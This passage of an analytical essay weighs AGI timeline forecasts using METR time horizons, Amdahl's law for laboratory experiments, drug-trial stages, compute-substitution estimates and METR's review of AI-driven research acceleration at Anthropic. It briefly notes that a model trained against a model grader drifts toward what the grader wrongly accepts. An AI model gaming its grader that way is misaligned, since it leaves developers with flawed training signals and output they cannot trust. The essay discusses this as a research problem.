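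In November, Naam returned to the question in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using OpenAI's newer data. He put OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after raising it to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening.

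Part of the gap comes from how METR measures human time. Its task lengths reflect the speed of a generally skilled programmer, and Naam writes that an expert who already knows the field might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers presumably work at closer to the expert's speed. If the full factor of ten applies, the unexplained gap shrinks from 33 to about three at OpenAI, and from 41 to about four at Google. Naam himself thinks the gaps are too large for this to explain.

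Requiring an 80% success rate also shortens the horizon. On real work, some attempts fail for reasons that have little to do with the task's length, such as a vague request, and these account for much of the 20% of attempts that are allowed to fail. Rough interpolation between OpenAI's October figures gives a horizon of a little over two hours at a 50% success rate. This figure matters more to someone who can easily discard a bad result, whereas a fully automated research process would need the higher success rate.

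Agents can be very useful at either level. Infobae reports that in an internal survey, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Naam doesn't dispute that the tools are useful, but he argues that they still need skilled people to direct and correct them. He notes that Anthropic's own chart of AI's role in its research showed no tasks completed fully autonomously.

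METR knows that its benchmark covers only part of real work and has been trying to improve its measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving fast and getting harder to measure. They are getting harder to measure because of the problem in premise 2. Long and open-ended tasks are expensive to score, so evaluators run out of good tests at about the same point as developers run out of good training signals.

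*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists how the gap between clean and messy work will develop as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The experiments it reviews include a real café and shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

### Training without a mechanical checker

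Developers can train models on work that no program can check. An expert can write a list of criteria for a good answer, such as whether a medical reply mentions the main risks, and a second model can mark each attempt against the list. The marks serve as the score in step 3. If a model can judge work better than it can produce it, this method could extend reinforcement learning to writing, analysis and planning.

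OpenAI's classifier shows that companies already trust models to judge messy research work, at least for statistics. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time may still produce a decent average. Using a model to grade work in training is harder, because the model being trained will drift towards whatever the grader wrongly accepts, much as with the stored answers to the sorting test. The grader also needs to recognise quality. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers said agents lacked "research taste" and produced "AI slop" that people had to review closely. A grader with the same weakness could not train another model to overcome it. Experts can keep correcting the grader, but then human time becomes a limit again.

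Skill could instead transfer, so that a model trained on proofs and programs also becomes better at other work. The evidence is mixed. In December 2025 OpenAI released FrontierScience, a set of more than 700 questions in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad-style questions but only 25% on the open-ended research tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*.

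Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, also found that AI systems scored much higher on science questions than on research tasks. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that the best score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, reached 93% in 2025, above an expert baseline of 81.2%. But the best systems scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, which requires them to reproduce the results of astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, another test of research skills, the best system scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for people with PhDs.

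These results show limited transfer in the models of 2025 and early 2026, and newer models may do much better. They are also imperfect evidence for premise 2. ReplicationBench is fairly easy to check because a replication has a known result to compare with, so the low scores there probably have more to do with the length and complexity of the work than with checking it. A checker makes training possible, but someone still has to build enough practice tasks of the right kind.

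OpenAI's November figures are more encouraging about transfer, since success on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled in seven months. But the company may also have trained its models on similar tasks, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from transfer.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, argues instead that AI research is "surprisingly similar" to the kind of mathematics AI does best, because persistence can uncover many easy gains. He thinks AI could therefore become good at improving AI as suddenly as it became good at mathematics. If he is right, broad transfer is unnecessary at first. Transformer describes how the rest might follow. AI would automate its own research, find a way to learn as efficiently as people do, and then need only a little real-world data to master each new field.

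METR's investigation of Anthropic gives this argument some support. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic withheld some of the key evidence from publication, and Naam cites economists who think that higher spending explains much of the speed-up. The measure is an internal capability index. If it resembles Epoch's, it is based on benchmarks, so it could rise quickly even while AI improves slowly at messy work.

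### What follows for 2030

Premise 2 gives the order in which capabilities are automated, but not the delay between them. Under Hassabis's definition, the slowest capability sets the date of AGI, so the jump on FrontierMath does not by itself make 2030 more likely. A 33-fold gap on real work does not rule out 2030 either, because closing it takes only about five doublings. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon would match the benchmark-based estimate of roughly nine hours by mid-2028 if it doubled every four months from November 2026, or by late 2031 if it doubled once a year. A system that reliably does nine-hour research tasks would still fall well short of AGI as Hassabis defines it.

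The premise that checkable work is automated first is also compatible with Amodei's forecast, which depends on AI research being checkable enough for AI to automate it. Automated researchers could then work on everything else. For Hassabis's forecast to hold, some essential part of that research, or of the other capabilities on his list, must resist automatic checking for several more years. AI research includes both kinds of work. A computer can test a bug fix in minutes, but nobody can score a new research direction until someone has spent time and computing power trying it.

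## Experiments in the natural sciences as a limit on speed

The World Economic Forum transcript shows that Hassabis was answering a question about the date of AGI when he said at Davos that chemistry and physics would take longer to automate than coding. People use this point to support two claims. The first is that experiments delay the benefits of AGI, because even a brilliant system has to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond before it can produce a new medicine. The second is that they delay the building of AGI, because developers cannot train or test a system in chemistry, biology or physics faster than experiments in those fields produce results.

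Slow experiments affect a forecast of when AI will reach human-level ability only if they slow the development of AI itself. Slow drug trials, for example, could hold back cures for decades without delaying human-level AI. Most of the evidence, however, is about how experiments delay the benefits of AI.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. Let L be the share of a project's time that goes on laboratory work, and suppose AI leaves that work as slow as before but makes everything else s times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

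1 / (L + (1 − L)/s)

Suppose a project takes six months of laboratory work and four months of reading, planning and analysis. If AI makes the non-laboratory work ten times faster, those four months shrink to 0.4. The project then takes 6.4 months instead of ten, so it is about 1.56 times as fast. If the non-laboratory work took no time, the six months in the laboratory would remain, and the project would be about 1.67 times as fast.

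| Laboratory share of the time | Speed-up if the rest is ten times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 60% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 30% | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 10% | 5.26 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.90 | 20 |

When experiments take up a large share of research time, it hardly matters whether AI thinks ten times or a million times faster than people. The size of that share matters far more, and it varies widely. A theoretical physicist may spend almost no time on experiments, while someone studying ageing in mice spends years waiting for the mice to get old.

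The calculation assumes a fixed amount of laboratory work and a single project. People who expect AI to transform science quickly usually reject one or both assumptions.

### Why Amodei still expects fast biology

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, accepts that experiments will slow AI down. The essay covers the five to ten years after "powerful AI" exists, so it is mostly about benefits. He imagines millions of copies of a model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and lists five things that would still limit them:

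- **Speed of the outside world:** cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- **Need for data:** particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity:** nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, because small errors grow exponentially.
- **Constraints from humans:** these include the legal requirements for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
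- **Physical laws:** nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

He nevertheless guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, a tenfold speed-up. He claims that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back more than a shortage of laboratory time, because the same few researchers often make several of them and successful projects are often small and poorly funded. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Many of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue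 them at the same time.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists in the 1980s knew of many odd features of bacteria, most of which did not lead to a revolutionary tool, and trying to exploit them all would have taken a lot of laboratory time. Repeated success may also partly reflect money and equipment, since famous researchers tend to have more of both.

Under Amdahl's law, if laboratory work takes 60% of a project and AI makes the thinking instantaneous, a tenfold speed-up still requires cutting the laboratory time to a sixth of what it was. Amodei expects AI to achieve some of that by inventing better methods, such as replacing experiments on live animals with experiments on cells in a dish. He also relies heavily on parallel work. A field that runs ten times as many projects can make ten times as many discoveries a year, even if each project takes as long as before. But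 it would need far more laboratory capacity, and the first results would arrive no sooner.

Even he does not think unlimited intelligence would remove the delay. He is "very skeptical" that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because experiments take time and researchers need some minimum number of rounds of experiments to learn what they cannot deduce by logic alone.

### A trial with laboratory novices

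Language models outperform experts on some tests of biological knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

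The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, which together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and did so about six days sooner on average. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success modestly less likely or much more likely. The AI group also had higher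 completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

The trial cannot show that AI made no difference, because too few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. It is better evidence against a very large effect, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models.

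The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because copying someone's hand movements is easier than following written instructions. Trained researchers can spot bad advice and ask better questions, so they may gain more.

The trial measured what people could do with AI's help rather than what AI can do, but it still illustrates how slowly physical tests produce results. It took eight weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks in. By the time the results came out in February 2026, the companies had newer models.

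### Automated laboratories

Amodei expects AI to run experiments partly by controlling laboratory robots, which can work at night and don't need a video to learn how to hold a pipette. How much this helps depends on what takes up the laboratory time. Suppose that two of the six laboratory months in the ten-month project above are spent handling samples and four are spent waiting for cells to grow. Robots that make the handling ten times faster cut the laboratory work to 4.2 months. With the faster thinking, the whole project takes 4.6 months, and the speed-up rises from 1.56 to about 2.2. Waiting then makes up almost nine-tenths of the project.

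The checking can also go wrong. In 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that none of the materials was new, partly because the automated analysis of the X-ray measurements was unreliable. The robots had produced samples quickly, but people still had to work out what they were. If developers had used the laboratory's results to train a model, they would have rewarded it for many false discoveries.

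### From a drug candidate to a clinical result

Medicine has some of the longest waits. Hassabis has experienced them as head of Isomorphic Labs, which he founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold and design drugs with AI. In 2025, he said its drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of that year. At Davos in January 2026, he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. In November 2026, he declined to give a new target for the company's first cancer drug, according to NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round*. NDTV also reported him saying that the company's regulatory submissions were on track and that it would have more to announce in 2027.

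By then the company had raised at least $7.7 billion without disclosing a single clinical programme, as BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C* points out. Accounts of how close it is to a trial differ. NDTV reports that its first cancer programme is near preclinical studies, which come before any tests on people. An older, undated profile, The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*, reports that several candidates are already in the studies needed to apply for human trials. Isomorphic Labs (2026) itself mentions "positive preclinical results". The accounts may differ because "preclinical" can mean anything from an early test on cells to a formal safety study in animals.

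Experiments are probably only part of the reason for the delay. Hassabis told NDTV that the company is building a platform to produce hundreds of drugs a year rather than concentrating on any one. A company focused on getting a single drug into trials might have done so earlier.

Rentosertib, a drug from another company, Insilico Medicine, illustrates the later stages more clearly. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. AI identified the protein the drug acts on and helped design the molecule.

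| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers choose a target in the body and design a molecule to act on it | Isomorphic, founded in 2021, has more than 20 programmes under way |
| Preclinical | Researchers test the molecule in cells and animals | Isomorphic's first cancer programme is at or near this stage |
| Phase I | A small group of people take the drug, mainly to test its safety | Isomorphic has not announced a trial |
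| Phase II | Doctors look for signs that it works and compare doses | Rentosertib: 71 patients, results at 12 weeks |
| Phase III | Doctors compare it with a placebo or existing treatment in more patients | Rentosertib: 320 patients planned, 52 weeks of treatment |
| Approval | A regulator reviews the results | Rentosertib: three to four years after the start of Phase III, if all goes well |

In the earlier trial, patients on the highest daily dose of rentosertib gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, as Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) reports. Patients on a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The trial had only 71 patients, so doctors need a larger and longer one to find out whether the benefit is real and lasts. The first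 patient in the larger trial received a dose in September 2026. In Insilico Medicine's announcement (2026), the lead investigator estimates three to four years, which implies approval between late 2029 and late 2030.

The 52 weeks of treatment make up only about a quarter to a third of that time. Most of the rest presumably goes on recruiting patients, analysing results and dealing with regulators, and AI or better rules might shorten it. But the trial measures how much lung capacity patients lose in a year, so the last patient to join still needs a year of treatment. Amodei argues that drugs with large, obvious effects get through trials faster, and notes that COVID vaccines took nine months. His argument applies less well to a disease that progresses slowly.

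Hassabis evidently does not think that AGI has to wait for clinical results, since he moved his forecast for AGI earlier during 2026 even though his company's first trial was delayed. In October, Exame (2026) reported his new estimate of two to three years and noted that Isomorphic's drug candidates had yet to reach clinical evaluation. If he and the lead investigator of the rentosertib trial are both right, AGI will probably arrive before regulators approve a drug that is already in Phase III.

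### Ways to shorten the wait

Protein structure prediction is the best case for replacing experiments with simulation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and determining that shape in a laboratory can be slow and expensive. AlphaFold predicts a plausible shape in seconds. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis recalls that DeepMind had used it on all 200 million proteins known to science within a year.

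AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had measured over 30 to 40 years, which Hassabis calls "just about enough data". It has now made more than 1,000 predictions for every structure in that training set. These predictions replace a huge amount of laboratory work, but they were possible only because biologists had already done the earlier experiments. If biologists had started measuring proteins in 2015, AlphaFold would have been delayed, however good its design.

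Hassabis looks for three conditions before applying this kind of AI to a problem:

1. It involves searching a vast number of combinations.
2. There is enough data to learn from, or a simulator that can generate some.
3. There is a clear quantity to maximise or minimise.

Much of biology does not meet the second condition. The data exist, but Amodei, who used to collect protein measurements, describes even large data sets as noisy and incomplete.

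Hassabis's longer-term aim is a virtual cell, a simulation accurate enough for researchers to explore ideas on a computer and use the laboratory only to confirm results. If exploration takes up five of the six laboratory months in the example, and simulation replaces all five, the project takes 1.4 months, which is about seven times as fast. A virtual cell is still some way off. AlphaFold 3, the latest version he discusses, predicts how pairs of molecules interact, whereas a cell involves cascades of many interactions. He suggests modelling a single pathway next, and then perhaps a yeast cell.

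In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported that its newer drug-design system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. According to The Pharma Letter, nobody has independently replicated the results. Better predictions should mean fewer failed molecules, but they do not show whether a drug is safe in people.

Running independent experiments in parallel saves time, and choosing experiments well saves time and materials. Suppose a chemist has 1,024 compounds, exactly one of which kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. Testing them one after another could take almost 20 years. With enough equipment, she could test them all in one week. Or she could find the active compound in ten weeks with only ten tests, by mixing half the compounds together, testing the mixture, and repeatedly halving whichever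 group contains the active one.

The example shows why a fixed laboratory share in Amdahl's law is too pessimistic, although real problems are rarely this tidy, since compounds interfere with one another and tests give wrong answers. More equipment or better reasoning can each cut the time enormously. The minimum time is the number of rounds that must happen in sequence, multiplied by the time each round takes. A drug that needs three successive year-long trials will take at least three years to test, even with a thousand hospitals.

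### Do experiments delay AGI itself?

Amodei partly supports the claim that experiments in the natural sciences limit the speed of progress. He writes that intelligent agents need to interact with the world both to accomplish things and to learn, and adds in a footnote that the physical world will limit how fast they learn this way. He does not estimate how long the delay would be.

There are good reasons to think the delay from experiments could be small. Human scientists learn most of what they know from other people's experiments, and AI systems can learn from the same records. AlphaFold, for example, learned from existing measurements. Developers can also use old discoveries as tests. The Einstein test, for which Hassabis gives a knowledge cut-off of 1910 in his conversation with Manyika, needs no new experiment because physicists already know that general relativity passed its early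 tests.

Records leave a lot out, however. Researchers often don't publish failed experiments, so a model's training data contains too few of the failures that teach scientists what not to try. Much practical skill is never written down either, as the popularity of YouTube in the laboratory trial suggests. The number of great historical discoveries that can be used as tests is also limited. A developer who repeatedly trained a system on them would soon make it good at rediscovering them, without knowing whether it could discover anything new.

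If a system does have to learn from fresh experiments, the delay depends on how many successive rounds of feedback it needs and how long each one takes. Fifty week-long rounds take about a year, while 50 month-long rounds take more than four. If the month-long rounds began at the end of 2026, they would finish in early 2031, just too late for a forecast of 2030. More laboratories would give the system more examples in each round but would not make cells grow faster. A system that learned as much from one experiment as a good graduate student does would need far fewer rounds, so the delay depends heavily on how well the system learns from few examples, one of the abilities Hassabis listed as missing.

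Experiments could also delay the recognition of AGI. Physicists might need years to confirm the kind of new theory that Hassabis's definition requires, even though the system that proposed it would have had the ability all along. A forecast of when AGI will exist should therefore give an earlier date than a forecast of when scientists will agree that it exists. Hassabis's 50% figure was for the existence of such a system, so slow confirmation would not make him wrong, though scientists might not know until well after 2030 whether one existed by that year.

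## Experiments in AI research as a limit on self-improvement

Experiments in AI research need chips, electricity and time, but not the cells or patients that biology and medicine require. A large experiment can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Premise 5 is that the self-improvement loop may not close soon without humans. Its truth depends partly on how much these needs slow down a laboratory that has become much faster at everything else. Hassabis and Amodei disagree more on this premise than on any other.

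### Where the cycle waits

AI research runs in a cycle. A researcher has an idea for a better algorithm, writes the code, tests it on a small or medium-sized model and analyses the result. The company then combines the successful ideas in a large training run, and the new model helps with the next round of research.

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still waits |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Reading papers, proposing variations | Someone has to judge which ideas deserve a test |
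| Code | Writing and debugging | People review important changes |
| Experiment | Setting up and watching the run | Free chips, and the running time itself |
| Analysis | Statistics, charts, comparisons | Unclear results need further runs |
| Large training run | Spotting faults early | Weeks or months on a very large number of chips |

A small group of AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 expected AI to take over coding and debugging first. Progress since then has been uneven even on these steps, which need few chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but still fail most complex debugging tests.

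Most of the computing power that companies spend on research is experiment compute, which is used to try out ideas rather than for final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. AI systems that do research also need chips, so they compete with the experiments they are supposed to speed up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

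Early in 2026 Hassabis said that a shortage of memory chips was holding back research as well as products, because researchers need many chips to test whether an idea works at scale. Robots, the hardware obstacle he raised at Davos, also cause delays, because a company can copy a better algorithm in minutes but has to manufacture a better robot.

However, the supply of chips is growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. They add that limits on power, capital and wider economic growth may slow this growth. A shortage of chips therefore ties the speed of research to how fast companies can build and power data centres, but does not stop research altogether.

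### A formula for the compute limit

How much a shortage of chips matters depends on whether better thinking can make up for it. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The usual choice here is

output = (a·labour^r + (1 − a)·compute^r)^(1/r)

Output is the useful research done in a given time. Labour includes the work of AI researchers, compute is the computing power used for experiments, and a is the weight of labour. r determines the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily labour can replace compute. At s = 0, every piece of research needs the two in fixed proportions. Economists call the inputs substitutes when s is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

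The table gives the rise in output when labour increases and compute does not, with a = 0.5.

| Increase in labour | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

At s = 0.5, a company with a million brilliant AI researchers could not do research even twice as fast as before unless it also got more chips. At s = 2, the same researchers could make up for the missing chips, for example by designing cleverer experiments. The three columns are fairly close together with ten times the labour but differ enormously with 100 times. Disagreement about s therefore affects forecasts of an explosive acceleration much more than forecasts of a moderate one.

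### Attempts to estimate s

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, inferred s from what AI companies had bought. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. When its relative price halves, a company that minimises its research costs will buy four times as much compute per researcher if s = 2, twice as much if s = 1, and about 1.4 times as much if s = 0.5. Whitfill and Wu fitted a line to the actual changes and got s = 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute.

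They then tried a second version, because an idea that helps a small model may fail on a large one. Here the second input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. These experiments have become more expensive because the best models have grown faster than the price of computing has fallen. The estimate of s fell to −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative s, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also increases.

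| Data | s with raw compute | s with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results within each column as qualitatively similar. This slightly overstates the similarity in the raw-compute column, where a different way of calculating prices brings s below 1, to 0.89. The change matters less in practice than it might seem, because with a = 0.5, an s of 0.89 caps output at about 325 times its starting level.

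The most important data, on research computing, are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for it, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The estimate of 90% for experiments in the same year implies nine times as much as on training. An error of the same size everywhere would not affect s, but a ratio that changed over the decade would. The fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the second version, because the researchers want to measure the effect of the number of frontier-scale experiments, and a fixed ratio means that number never changes.

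Neither version is clearly right. If raw compute were the correct input, as the first version assumes, adjusting for the size of the best models should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. The second version is weakened by poor data. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They would like companies to give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

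Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI that could fully replace human researchers would cause an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

θ·A^φ·F^λ

Here F is the research output from the earlier formula and θ is a constant. λ is at most 1 and allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. φ measures whether earlier progress makes further progress easier or harder. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers, which feeds back into F. Explosive growth then requires:

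- φ + λ > 1, if s is above 1
- φ + aλ > 1, if s = 1
- φ > 1, if s is below 1

The last condition is very demanding. If φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could already set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. But reaching AGI by 2030 does not require an explosion. A few years of progress at two or three times the old speed could be enough, and that is possible under a much wider range of assumptions.

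Later work has not settled the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on compute as mixed, and the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) omits limits on experiment compute.

### Was the feedback strong enough in September?

Cunningham and colleagues avoided having to know s. They asked how much a more capable model contributes to its successor, whatever the reason. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that continues without any growth in staff or chips, multiplies three numbers:

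1. The return to research is how much algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%. They put it at 1, because both research effort and the efficiency of algorithms had been growing about threefold a year.
2. The second number is how much research effort rises in effect when models become more capable. It is the hardest to measure.
3. The last is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. They took it as 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

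The product has to exceed 1 for the feedback to sustain itself. With these values, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the actual rise since the launch of coding agents was about 9% per point. At that rate, one extra point leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about a third of a point. The gains keep shrinking but add up to about 2.4 points, including the first, so feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still more than double progress.

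Other published estimates of the return to research could close the gap between 9% and 15%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI, which would put the threshold between about 13% and 8% if they applied here. It is just as possible that the threshold is above 15%. The 100-fold growth in coding agents' share of OpenAI's computing suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, which would mean a lower return and so a higher threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and they think the 9% has been rising.

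They also describe how an acceleration could stall, and call the result a "growth spurt". If a model's running cost has two parts and AI reduces only one, the total can't fall below the other, as in Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

AI could also become steadily better at the narrow skills that improve algorithms, such as optimising code, without improving as much at everything else. The loop would then keep speeding up while broader abilities lagged behind. This possibility matters more for Hassabis's definition of AGI.

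### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic has published several measures of how much of its research AI now does. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. It also reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

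More code does not necessarily mean more progress, but Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher at Anthropic achieves. If researchers spent half their time on other work and needed a fixed amount of it for every piece of code, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that they found ways to use extra code in place of other work. Some of his colleagues disagree, and one reader objected that easier coding may let companies test more product ideas while finding good ones only about as often as before.

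Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it if its overall rate of progress doubles from the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly caused the doubling. In September Anthropic found no sustained doubling caused by AI. In the documentation for Opus 5.5, a model released that month, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz. It later gave a figure of about 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. By early November, Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

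### METR's investigation

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of the self-improvement loop so far. From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published the results on 5 November.

The team saw Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, and figures for training compute, staff numbers and spending on running AI agents. It also read internal surveys and documents on what AI had contributed without human help. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive.

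METR found that the pace had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team reached this conclusion, but some members disagreed.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This means Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, according to METR, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*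 reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

The confidence interval does not cover all the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That is just short of the doubling in Anthropic's policy, so the September and November findings conflict less than the headlines suggest. The baselines also differ,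 since METR compares the current pace with an average and the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, believes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

Staff gave much higher figures for themselves. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had said about half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains do not translate directly into company-wide progress. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, broad questions and framing.

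METR saw no evidence that experiment compute, training compute, data or a lack of better algorithms would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, which is the question that matters most for premise 5. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more information, and it said it was not confident in this conclusion.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR could say only that Anthropic had made redactions and which of METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

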